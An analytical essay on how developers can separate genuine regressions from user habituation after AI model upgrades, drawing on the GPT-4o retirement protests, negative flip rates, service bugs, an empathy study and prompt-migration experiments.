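On 7 August 2025, established ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o and the ability to choose it. The model that replaced it was unfamiliar, had a cooler manner, and was affected by the routing fault for part of that day. Any of these changes could have prompted an angry post, and because they happened together, the number of angry posts can't show how much each one contributed.

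Sorting the posts by theme is of limited help in separating real defects from unfamiliarity. On Reddit, the themes that grew most after GPT-5's release were a perceived decline in performance (up 9.3 points), disappointment after the hype (8.8), a sense of being downgraded (7.4), frustration at removed features (6.8) and inconsistent behaviour (5.9). Posts about declining performance could result from a real defect, but also from old prompts that no longer suited the model or from users who took terse answers as a sign that it was less intelligent.

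The theme of a complaint can change while its cause stays the same. Claude 4.1, released in August 2025, was the only Anthropic model that significantly increased the share of negative posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues traced the increase partly to a fault from 28 to 31 August, which Anthropic acknowledged, and partly to new weekly usage limits. Anthropic announced the limits about two weeks before the release and imposed them about three weeks after it. Before the release, users complained about pricing and limits. Afterwards, when the limits interrupted their work, their complaints fell under the themes of inconsistent behaviour and unmet expectations. A developer who looked only at the themes could have mistaken the effect of the limits for a defect in the model.

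Emotional language also doesn't show that a complaint is only about attachment. Replika's users lost a specific function that newcomers couldn't get either, so the update made the product worse for those who wanted it. Yet their posts expressed more sadness than posts about GPT-5 and more often described the companion's personality as entirely lost, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The same paper describes a survey that asked Replika users to imagine losing various things. They did not expect losing their AI companion to disappoint them noticeably more than losing a favourite app, brand or car, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except a pet. Developers who ask users only about disappointment may therefore overlook grief.

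De Freitas notes that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users, and he expects them to react more strongly than the average person. Comparing posts from the weeks before and after a release doesn't remove this bias, because a release also changes who posts. If the share of negative posts rises from 20% to 33%, some regular posters may have become unhappy with the model, or unhappy people who had never posted before may have started posting. A researcher could check which happened by following the same accounts across the release date.

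When OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users but not to free users, it could have used its own feedback to test how much of the anger came from the forced removal, since it knows who pays. Both groups had the same GPT-5, so a sharp drop in anger among paying users and almost none among free users would have been evidence that the removal was a major cause. The two groups differ in other ways, however, and the comparison would have worked only until OpenAI changed GPT-5's tone. The studies of public posts do not separate the two groups.

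### The 0.1% figure

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it wrote that the vast majority of usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This suggests that fewer people wanted the old model than the volume of protest implied. If most people had badly wanted it, more of those who could select it would presumably have done so. The figure is weaker evidence of how much the remaining users valued GPT-4o, or of whether the August complaints were justified.

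OpenAI does not say which users its 0.1% figure covers or how many of them could select GPT-4o. It had restored the model for paying users, so if the total includes free users, most of those counted may not have had the option. If, for illustration, 5% of the users counted could select GPT-4o, then 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the option. The figure is also daily, so if people who liked GPT-4o used it one day in five, about 10% of those with the option would be using it at least occasionally. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either assumption is close. Even without these adjustments, 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

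The default also pushed the number down, because a user who did nothing got the newer model, while a user who wanted GPT-4o had to pick it as a legacy option. Sensitive chats could also be switched to another model, so some people who had selected GPT-4o for emotional conversations may have stopped selecting it. The people who cared most may also have left. A subscriber who cancelled in September because GPT-4o no longer felt the same is counted neither in the 0.1% nor in the total it was calculated from.

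How often people use something is a poor guide to how much they would miss it. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February, just when OpenAI was reporting that almost nobody used the model. Both can be true if a small group cared a great deal. The posts don't establish how large that group was, since they came from only 6,270 accounts over eight months, and some of those people may have already stopped using GPT-4o.

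By January 2026, users were choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had adjusted in response to the complaints about GPT-5. Their preference for GPT-5.2 may mean that people were wrong to dislike GPT-5 in August, but it could equally mean that OpenAI had fixed what they disliked. It would be more informative to track the people who chose GPT-4o in the week it came back and count how many still chose it in January, how many had moved to a newer model and how many had cancelled. A gradual move to newer models would suggest that the old habit had faded or the successor had improved, but cancellations would suggest neither.

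### Sorting complaints into testable claims

Complaints aren't enough to determine why users are unhappy, but they are a good source of claims to test. Of the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 63% gave two kinds of reason, so researchers should sort individual claims rather than whole posts. A complaint such as "It's cold, it forgets my instructions and you never asked me" contains three claims, and each needs a different check.

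It also helps to count people instead of posts. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 complaints after a release. Ten people wrote 280 of them, all about the old model's personality. Another 400 people wrote the rest, and 120 of those people each reported once that the new model drops rows from tables. Personality then accounts for 28% of the posts and missing rows for 12%, but only 2% of the people complained about personality, while 29% reported missing rows.

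Next, the developer rewrites each claim as a prediction that could be false. The table gives examples for complaints like those that followed GPT-5.

| Complaint | Claim to test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "It forgets what I told it" | The successor loses track of instructions more often | It fails more often than the incumbent on the same saved conversations |
| "My prompts stopped working" | Prompts written for the incumbent hold the successor back | Rewritten prompts remove most of the gap |
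| "It's cold" | Its tone is worse for people in general | People with no history with the incumbent also prefer the old tone |
| "It isn't my friend any more" | The user is attached to a particular persona | The user favours the incumbent more strongly when the names are showing |
| "You forced this on me" | The removal caused the anger | Complaints fall when the old model returns and the successor stays the same |
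| "I'm not getting the model I picked" | The system switches models without telling the user | Server logs show a different model from the one selected |

The result in the right-hand column must be one that a rival explanation would not produce. "Users say it is cold" doesn't meet this requirement in the third row, because users would say so whether the tone was bad or merely new. If new users like the tone and established users don't, habituation becomes the more likely explanation, although a selection effect could produce the same pattern.

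Such checks are possible only if each complaint is recorded with the date, the user's plan, the model that actually answered and, if the user agrees, the conversation itself. The date matters most when the company is changing several things in the same month, as the complaints about Claude's usage limits show. Having the conversation also lets a developer start work after a single report if an engineer can reproduce the problem, such as the model dropping the last rows of a table. A vague complaint such as "it got dumber" can't be checked that way, and even a thousand of them only justify a broader search.

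Wu's categories give an idea of how much of a protest can be tested. About 40% of the posts with enough content to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 31% cited its style or the quality of its responses, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent, and 11% cited personal support or a history of working together. A developer can test most of these reasons by comparing models. Of the same posts, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, which a developer can measure in users but not fix by improving answers. The shares overlap, and they are rough because a language model, GPT-4o mini, coded the posts. Wu has so far checked its reliability only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

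The remaining reasons are not about either model's behaviour. In 29% of the posts with a reason, users said that OpenAI had no right to make the change in this way, and 25% appealed to wider social values. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to GPT-4o. Comparing the models' answers cannot settle these demands. A developer should record them separately and pass them to whoever decides on notice periods and access to old models. Otherwise, they will be counted as complaints that the new model is worse.

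## Checking first whether the new model is worse

Once a developer has turned complaints into testable claims, it should test the claims about defects first. Habit, attachment and dislike of change can explain almost any complaint, so a developer who starts with them may never look for another cause. A defect check can confirm or refute a complaint, and it requires only prompts and the two models, not participants. An undiscovered defect also distorts the results of later tests. If the new model drops the last rows of tables, people will vote against it in a blind comparison and new users will dislike it too, for reasons unrelated to habit. The developer will then have to repeat those comparisons after engineers fix the defect.

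Some defects are obvious once somebody checks for them. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) describes how three versions of Anthropic's small model Haiku treated doctests, which are examples in a program's documentation that can be run to check the code. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. A programmer who complained that Haiku 3.5 deleted tests was therefore reporting a real regression.

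### Turning complaints into tests

A defect check uses a fixed set of prompts, each with a rule for judging the answer. The new model's wording can differ from the old one's as long as its answers meet the same requirements. To test the complaint about tables, the developer can ask both models to reformat 50 tables of different lengths and have a program count the rows. To test "it forgets my instructions", the developer can start a conversation with an instruction to answer in French and check whether the tenth reply is still in French. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that developers keep a small set of test cases from core workflows and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change.

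A test set built only from complaints would make the new model look worse than it is, because users rarely write in about a task that has started to work. The developer also needs a random sample of ordinary requests, chosen before anyone has seen the results. Some of these will be prompts that users tuned to the old model, so a failure may still come from the prompt.

Both models should get the same prompts, tools and settings, and each prompt should be run several times because a language model's answer to the same question can vary. To measure how misleading a single run can be, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, gave two small open models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. On 425 questions, the success rate changed between the models by more than noise would explain. A single run of each model, with random variation turned off, missed 42%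 of these changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were noise.

Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. Across the three possible upgrades, they found 202 cases in which the newer model was reliably worse at a question, with a success rate at least 20 percentage points lower. When they compared one randomly drawn answer from each model, only 87 of the 202 cases looked like losses, and ten looked like gains.

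Running every prompt 50 times is expensive. Cacioli estimates that three runs are enough for fairly reliable scores, at least with small models, so a developer could run the whole set a few times and then repeat only the prompts on which the successor seems worse. The developer should judge those prompts only by the new runs. The successor will have done badly on some of them by chance the first time, so including the early runs would make it look worse than it is.

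When people score the answers, they shouldn't know which model wrote each one, because an engineer who helped build the successor may score its answers too generously. The developer can remove the models' names and shuffle the answers before anyone reads them.

Many developers use another language model as the judge, and they need to use the same version of it to score both models. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked successive models to grade how relevant passages of text were to search queries, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. With one prompt, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade exactly in 55.8% of cases on one test set, while its successor GPT-5 mini did so in only 35.6%. With another prompt, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. If a developer scored the old model's answers with one version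 of a judge and scores the new model's with a later version, any difference in scores could come from the judge. It is safer to keep the old model's answers and have one version of the judge score both sets.

The result can also depend on how strict the scoring is. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on a test of following instructions under strict rules, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the checker tolerated small differences in format. The strict score matters for customers whose software reads the answers automatically and may fail on a stray symbol. Someone reading the answer in a chat window might not notice the symbol. A developer who reports both scores can see which customers the new model is worse for.

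### Losses behind a better average

A negative flip is a case the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of tested cases that are negative flips. A positive flip is the reverse, and the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate.

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on 1,000 test cases, while 40 cases (4%) flip from right to wrong. Another 90 must then flip from wrong to right to give the net gain of 50. The table shows one way those gains and losses could be spread over three kinds of task.

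| Task (invented figures) | Cases | Incumbent right | Lost | Gained | Successor right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tables | 100 | 90 | 30 | 2 | 62 |
| Programming | 400 | 300 | 4 | 60 | 356 |
| Questions about documents | 500 | 410 | 6 | 28 | 432 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 800 | 40 | 90 | 850 |

A programmer would find this successor much better. An accountant who mostly works with long tables would see the share of correct answers fall from 90% to 62%, and would be right to complain. If the developer looked only at the average, the accountant's complaint would seem to come from habit.

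Average accuracy only loosely limits the negative flip rate. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 15%, because all 150 of the new model's errors could be on cases the old model got right. Published rates also use different denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old model got right, which would turn the 4% above into 40 out of 800, or 5%.

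Chance produces negative flips too. If two identical models each answer a question correctly 80% of the time, the first will be right and the second wrong in 16% of paired runs (0.8 × 0.2). A developer can find out how many flips to expect from chance by running the incumbent twice and comparing the answers.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out largely at Apple, found that a new model can get many questions wrong that the old one got right, even when average accuracy barely changes. The researchers fine-tuned two generations of the open model Llama for the same tasks. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy was 72.7% for Llama 1 and 72.9% for Llama 2, yet 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong. Such flips were rarer when the new model was clearly better. Between Microsoft's Phi 1.5 and Phi 2, accuracy on the same test rose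 by eight points and 3.1% of the questions flipped.

The researchers also tried to prevent flips by adding a small add-on to the new model. It was trained to match the new model's predictions where the add-on's own were already right, and the old model's where the add-on's were wrong. Their best result was for the Llama flips, which fell from 10.3% to 6.1%, the 40% reduction they report for the method. Accuracy also rose. For the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, the add-on slightly increased flips on that test.

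Echterhoff and colleagues argue that users also suffer when a new model replaces one wrong answer with another, because they may have learned to work around the old mistake. Those users would have to change their habits, but the model would not be worse, and the negative flip rate does not count such changes. The study did not survey users, so its evidence that flips cause dissatisfaction is indirect. The later studies also provide only indirect evidence, because they measure models' errors rather than users' ratings.

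In later work, Xu and Wu find that flips remain common in much stronger models. In the six comparisons where the average score rose, the new model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics problems but did reliably worse on 6% of them. Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models sometimes fail, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower.

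Losses can also cluster by subject. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 in Cacioli's test, but its answers to physics questions got worse more often than they got better. Another open model, Qwen 3, scored 2.8 points higher overall than its predecessor but did worse in law. The evidence for Qwen's losses is weaker, because Cacioli found about as many questions with worse answers after randomly shuffling the version labels.

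Developers would save work if they could predict which answers will flip without checking them. Sheng and Lu tried this on updates to small open models, using the new model's confidence and several measures of how much its output differed from the old model's. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the measures of difference more often helped with harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every task or update, so developers can use these signals to decide what to check first, but not to replace the tests.

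### Faults in the service

Users can get bad answers even when the model works perfectly, because the fault can be in the software that connects them to it. This software picks a model and a server, adds hidden instructions, sets how long the model reasons and limits how much of the conversation it receives. To locate a fault, the developer can run the same prompts directly on a fixed version of the model and through the service, with the settings and build that customers have. If the prompts fail only through the service, the fault is in the service.

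OpenAI's routing failure on 7 August 2025 is an example. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5's router assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano or pro), with an optional mode for harder reasoning. Platformer reports that some users suspected it was sending their questions to cheaper, less capable models. Altman's post about the failure did not say which variants users had been getting. A test that requested the regular variant by name would have bypassed the router and missed the failure.

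A failure that lasted only part of a day can't explain complaints about conversations a week later. In the same post, which Willison reproduced, Altman said that OpenAI was changing how the router chose between models and would make it clearer which one was answering. A user who doesn't know which model answered can't tell whether a disappointing answer came from the new model at its best or from a weaker variant.

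Anthropic's three bugs of August and September 2025 were harder to find, because most of them affected only some requests. One sent requests to the wrong servers. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious syntax errors in code. The third, a compiler bug, occasionally made the model skip the most probable next word. Whether this happened depended on things like how many requests the hardware was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

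Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. But an average score can miss a fault like the misrouting. Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, which spoil half of their answers. A test of 1,000 prompts would lose about four correct answers, too few to notice, while a user whose requests keep going to a faulty server would lose half of theirs. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in the affected period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

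Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with a routine change made that day to how the company spread requests across its servers. Users' reports helped Anthropic find some of what its own checks had missed. After undoing the compiler change for one model, it noticed complaints about another, Opus 3, that fitted the same bug. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, dates that finding to 12 September, 18 days after the compiler change went live. The company has since built more sensitive evaluations, added a check for unexpected characters and said it would test its live systems continuously.

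Faults in the service were again behind the complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026. There were three, and Anthropic says they did not affect developers who used its models directly through the API, the interface for other companies' software. One of them, a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. A developer sorting complaints by theme would probably have given those to a different team.

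Anthropic added the instruction to keep answers short on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Users who tried Opus 4.7 that week could easily have blamed the new model. A developer who compared the two models inside the product could have found no difference and missed the problem, because the instruction affected both. To catch this kind of fault, the developer also has to compare the older model's current answers with its answers from before the change.

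Day-to-day variation can be a clue to a fault in the service. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual check in which a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. It takes this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change, but one failure could also be chance. Several runs a day would show whether the failure rate had changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible and regularly running a few prompts that reveal characteristic behaviour.

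Users in these cases were right that quality had fallen, but some complaints from the same weeks may still have been wrong. Complaints may also continue after a repair. Fortune reported that one user told Anthropic after the 2026 postmortem that Claude Code had still been barely usable for days. That user may have run into another fault, not yet received the repair, or lost trust. The developer can rule out some of these explanations by rerunning the tests that exposed the original faults, then testing the new complaint separately.

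### Whether newer GPT models lost empathy

Complaints about personality are harder to test, but one study has tried. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) examined the claim that newer models had lost their empathy, which was common among people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement. They wrote 14 conversations in which a user seeks emotional support, each with ten fixed messages. They ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

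| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were not statistically significant (p = 0.115). Crisis detection, which means recognising that a user may be in danger and responding properly, improved significantly. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Advice safety got significantly worse, because the newer models more often gave advice that, under the scoring rules, should be left to professionals. The average fell by less than half a point, but in a conversation about panic attacks it fell from 9.68 for GPT-4o to 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

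These results are evidence against a large loss of empathy as the judge defined it, since the newer models scored slightly higher if anything. They are weaker evidence that nothing users cared about had changed. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to show that one was better. The judge scored whether a reply recognised and validated the user's feelings, which a reply can do in a tone that some users find cold. Every model also had instructions to be warm, which could have hidden a difference in how warm they are by default.

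The judge needs checking because it runs on EmpathyC, a platform belonging to the first author's company, and the study did not compare its scores with those of human experts. Keeman and Keeman disclose the connection and say that a validation study is under way.

The paper suggests that users remember GPT-4o as more empathetic because its replies varied more and included more memorable high points. However, o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never inspired a comparable protest. The paper attributes this to how few people used o4-mini for conversation. The researchers did not ask users what they remembered, so the explanation is untested.

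The choice of models also limits how far the study's results apply to the protest. GPT-5-mini is the smallest model of its generation that free users could have been expected to encounter, whereas most complainants were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 or its later versions. The study also used the models through the API, without ChatGPT's own instructions, memory or routing. A closer test would ask people to rate replies that GPT-4o and the full GPT-5 gave in ChatGPT, without knowing which model wrote which.

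## Testing whether old prompts are holding the new model back

A new model can pass every defect check and still give experienced users worse answers than the old model, because they still write prompts suited to the old one. Their saved custom instructions, favourite phrasings and sense of which answers need checking all come from months of using the old model, so a newcomer has none of them.

Model makers describe several ways an old prompt can go wrong. *Prompt Migration* (2025) quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which warns that the model follows instructions more closely than earlier models and infers fewer unstated rules. A habitual "be brief" may therefore produce answers that are too short. An old prompt can also leave out something the new model needs. Anthropic notes that customers who liked how earlier Claude models did more than the prompt asked may have to request this explicitly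 from Claude 4. Other instructions become unnecessary. Claude Opus 5 checks its own work by default, and asking for a final check makes it check too much, so Anthropic advises developers to delete such requests.

These companies have an interest in blaming disappointing upgrades on customers' prompts, and their guides contain few measurements. An exception is Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, which reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The removed instructions had therefore become unnecessary, but they may not have been doing any harm.

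### An experiment with image models

The best evidence on how much prompts matter when a model is upgraded comes from image generators. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) studied 1,893 people who each tried to reproduce a target image by describing it to a model. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewriting each prompt. Participants didn't know which model they had or that software might rewrite their prompts. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the model had no access to earlier attempts. Everyone earned $4, and the top-performing fifth earned another $8.

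The researchers measured how close each image came to the target with CLIP, a neural network that turns images into lists of numbers that software can compare. Because the same prompt can produce different images, they generated ten per prompt and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 without the automatic rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, and they more often refined their previous prompt instead of starting again.

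To find out how much of the gain came from these different prompts, the researchers later ran both groups' prompts on both models. The table shows scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written by people using | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

If F(model, prompts) is the average score for a model with a set of prompts, the total gain splits into two terms:

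gain = [F(new, old) − F(old, old)] + [F(new, new) − F(new, old)]

The model effect is what a user gains by changing only the model. The prompting effect is the further gain from prompts written for the new model. Jahani and colleagues put the model effect at 51% of the total gain and the prompting effect at 49%.

The split depends on whether the model or the prompts change first. If the prompts change first, while people still have DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, or 12% of the gain, and the new model adds the other 88%. When a company replaces someone's model, the 51–49 split applies, because the model changes first and the prompts follow. The longer prompts were not simply better prompts, since they helped little until people had a model that could use the extra detail.

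Automatic rewriting by GPT-4 was a poor substitute for people's own adjustments. It reduced DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58% (95% confidence interval, 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details that weren't in the target image or slightly changed what the person had asked for.

In the experiment, DALL-E 2 users' prompts produced better images on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, but a user who kept the old prompts would have missed about half of the improvement. Keeping old prompts makes results worse than before only when the model effect is negative.

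The near-even split is also less certain than it looks. The researchers had not planned the replay analysis in advance, and the prompting share was 45% with another measure of similarity and 56% after they standardised the scores. GPT-4 also altered 59% of the prompts from the DALL-E 3 group that was meant to have no automatic rewriting, despite a hidden instruction to leave them alone. The experiment dates from December 2023 and compared two groups of beginners, without following anyone through a change of model.

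Jahani and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why people adapt. They write the quality of the result as 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompts, and they subtract k for each unit of effort. The formula predicts that a better model narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled users, as happened in the experiment. But it can't represent an instruction that helps one model and harms another, because a higher θ always improves the result of the same effort. It also doesn't fit well with people writing longer prompts for the better model, because the best amount of effort, ln(θs/k)/(θs), falls as the model improves if k is small enough. The replay results don't depend on this formula.

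### What happens with text models

No equivalent experiment seems to exist in which people write prompts for randomly assigned text models. Logs of users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggest that people do change their wording for a new text model, but the logs don't show whether this gets them better answers. In most later studies, researchers take a prompt tuned for one model, usually by software, and try it on another.

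*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports a drop in accuracy when a prompt tuned for one model was used with a more capable one. On a bracket-matching task, the Flash model solved 91% of the problems with a prompt tuned for it. The more capable Pro model solved 80% with the same prompt and 72.5% without it. The prompt helped both models, but someone who had tuned it on Flash and then switched to Pro would have lost 11 percentage points. The researchers think a better prompt for Pro is possible. This is only one task, and Pro is a larger model rather than Flash's successor.

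Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a prompt that helped an older model and hurt a newer one. It told the model to solve school mathematics problems using only the information given, without common sense. In one problem, a host buys 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. When told only to think step by step, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests twice, and the strict rules prevented this. GPT-4o solved 97% of problems with the rules and 93% with the step-by-step prompt, while GPT-5 solved 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% without them. Khan attributes GPT-5's lower score to the rules making it read problems too literally. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4o was tested on 100 problems, once each, so its gain was only four problems. The paper also lists a version of GPT-5 dated October 2024, ten months before the model's release.

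Broader tests give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the model's usual prompt. But in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model improved another's solutions to chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16.

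Sometimes rewriting the old prompt doesn't help. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes moving a question-answering system from Claude 3 Haiku to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither people nor software produced a clearly better one. With some of the automatic rewrites, the model made fewer errors on the main test, but only because it declined to answer more often, and its accuracy fell on a second test.

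These differences may come from what the prompts contain. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* finds that instructions about meaning carry over reliably, while rules about output structure and provider-specific formatting need adapting. In that study, automatically translated prompts did as well as experts' prompts, in contrast to the 58% loss with DALL-E 3. This may be because the translated prompts were for structured predictions with known correct answers, while GPT-4 was rewriting descriptions of a picture it couldn't see.

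### Knowing when to trust the model

Better prompts can't correct a user's outdated expectations about where the model fails. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know this, she may make worse decisions about those patients than before, even though the new system is more accurate overall.

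The researchers tested the idea with an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so players could learn when to trust it.

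Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The first group's earnings improved, but the second group earned less than players whose Marvin had never been updated. The two updated versions were equally accurate and had equally complex error patterns, so the difference in earnings came from what players had learned before the update. The game is fairly direct evidence that experience with an old system can reduce the value of a better one, although the decisions were far simpler than a conversation with a chatbot.

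A player's earnings can fall sharply even when an update makes Marvin more accurate. A player who knows exactly where the original Marvin fails accepts its advice in the other 80% of rounds and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round (0.80 × 4). Suppose, as an extreme case, that the updated Marvin errs only where the player trusts it. The player still pays for a computed answer in 20% of rounds, where the advice is now right, accepts good advice in 65% and accepts bad advice in 15%. Average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per round (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

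Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it gets right everything the old system got right. Their compatibility score is the share of the old system's correct cases that the new one also gets right, so every negative flip lowers it. Retraining simple prediction programs on more data sometimes produced very low scores. One program that predicted deaths in hospital became better overall but got right only 40% of the cases the old version had got right.

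They also propose a way to train more compatible updates by minimising L + λD instead of the usual error measure L. D counts only errors on cases the old system got right, and λ sets how heavily to penalise them. Up to a point, this improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method to individual users, who may have learned to trust the same system on different cases.

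A developer can check for outdated expectations by showing long-time users a set of the new model's answers and asking which ones they would verify. If they would verify arithmetic that is nearly always right and accept quotations that are often wrong, they are still guarding against the old model's mistakes. They need to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make, and changing their prompts won't teach them that.

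### Crossing two sets of prompts with two models

To test whether prompts are the problem, a developer can run old and rewritten prompts on both models, as Jahani and colleagues did. The old prompts should come from established users' real work, with their permission, and include their custom instructions. People who have practised with the new model should rewrite them, and someone else should check that the rewriting hasn't changed the task. The rewriters can try out ideas on some tasks, but the developer should score the prompts on others, or the new prompts will have an unfair advantage.

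OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends starting from the smallest prompt that still does what the product requires. Microsoft (2026) similarly suggests cutting generic advice, such as "follow best practices", from old instruction files for coding models. An easy first check is therefore to run the old prompts with the custom instructions switched off. As in a defect check, both models need the same settings, including reasoning effort, as OpenAI advises for a move to one of its GPT-6 models.

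The invented scores below are percentages of tasks that each model completed acceptably.

| Prompts (invented figures) | Incumbent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts | 74 | 70 |
| Rewritten prompts | 75 | 81 |

On the first day, established users would see a fall of four points, from 74 to 70. Rewriting their prompts would then add 11, leaving them seven points above where they started. The two-term formula gives the same result, with a model effect of −4 and a prompting effect of +11. Rewriting adds only one point on the incumbent, so the other ten come from fitting the prompts to the successor, which the old prompts were holding back.

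The lower-left score, for the incumbent with the rewritten prompts, is easy to leave out, but it can reverse the conclusion. If it had been 85, rewriting would have added 11 points to both models. That would suggest the old prompts were poor for both. The successor would still be four points worse with either set, which would suggest a real regression. If rewriting had left the successor at 70, the developer would have no evidence that the prompts were the problem. But the rewriters might have missed a better prompt, so a failed rewrite is weaker evidence than a successful one.

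The ten-point figure combines all four scores, so it is less certain than any of them. If each score has an independent margin of error of two points, the combined margin is four. The developer also cannot subtract these points from H, the habituation term in the earlier accounting, because H is measured in votes. To find out how much of H comes from prompts, the developer would have to show established users answers to both sets of prompts in blind comparisons and measure how much the successor's share of votes rises.

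### Whether transition cost should count against the successor

If a new model is better only after users rewrite their prompts, one view is that the developer should discount low ratings from people who haven't done so yet. New users have no old prompts to rewrite, and established users rewrite theirs once and then keep the benefit. Rewriting may also take little effort. Jahani and colleagues' participants adapted by trial and error in a single session, with a median length of 22 minutes, and the researchers found no clear sign that skilled users gained more from adapting than others did. A developer who always treated the need to rewrite prompts as decisive could hardly ever release a model that works differently.

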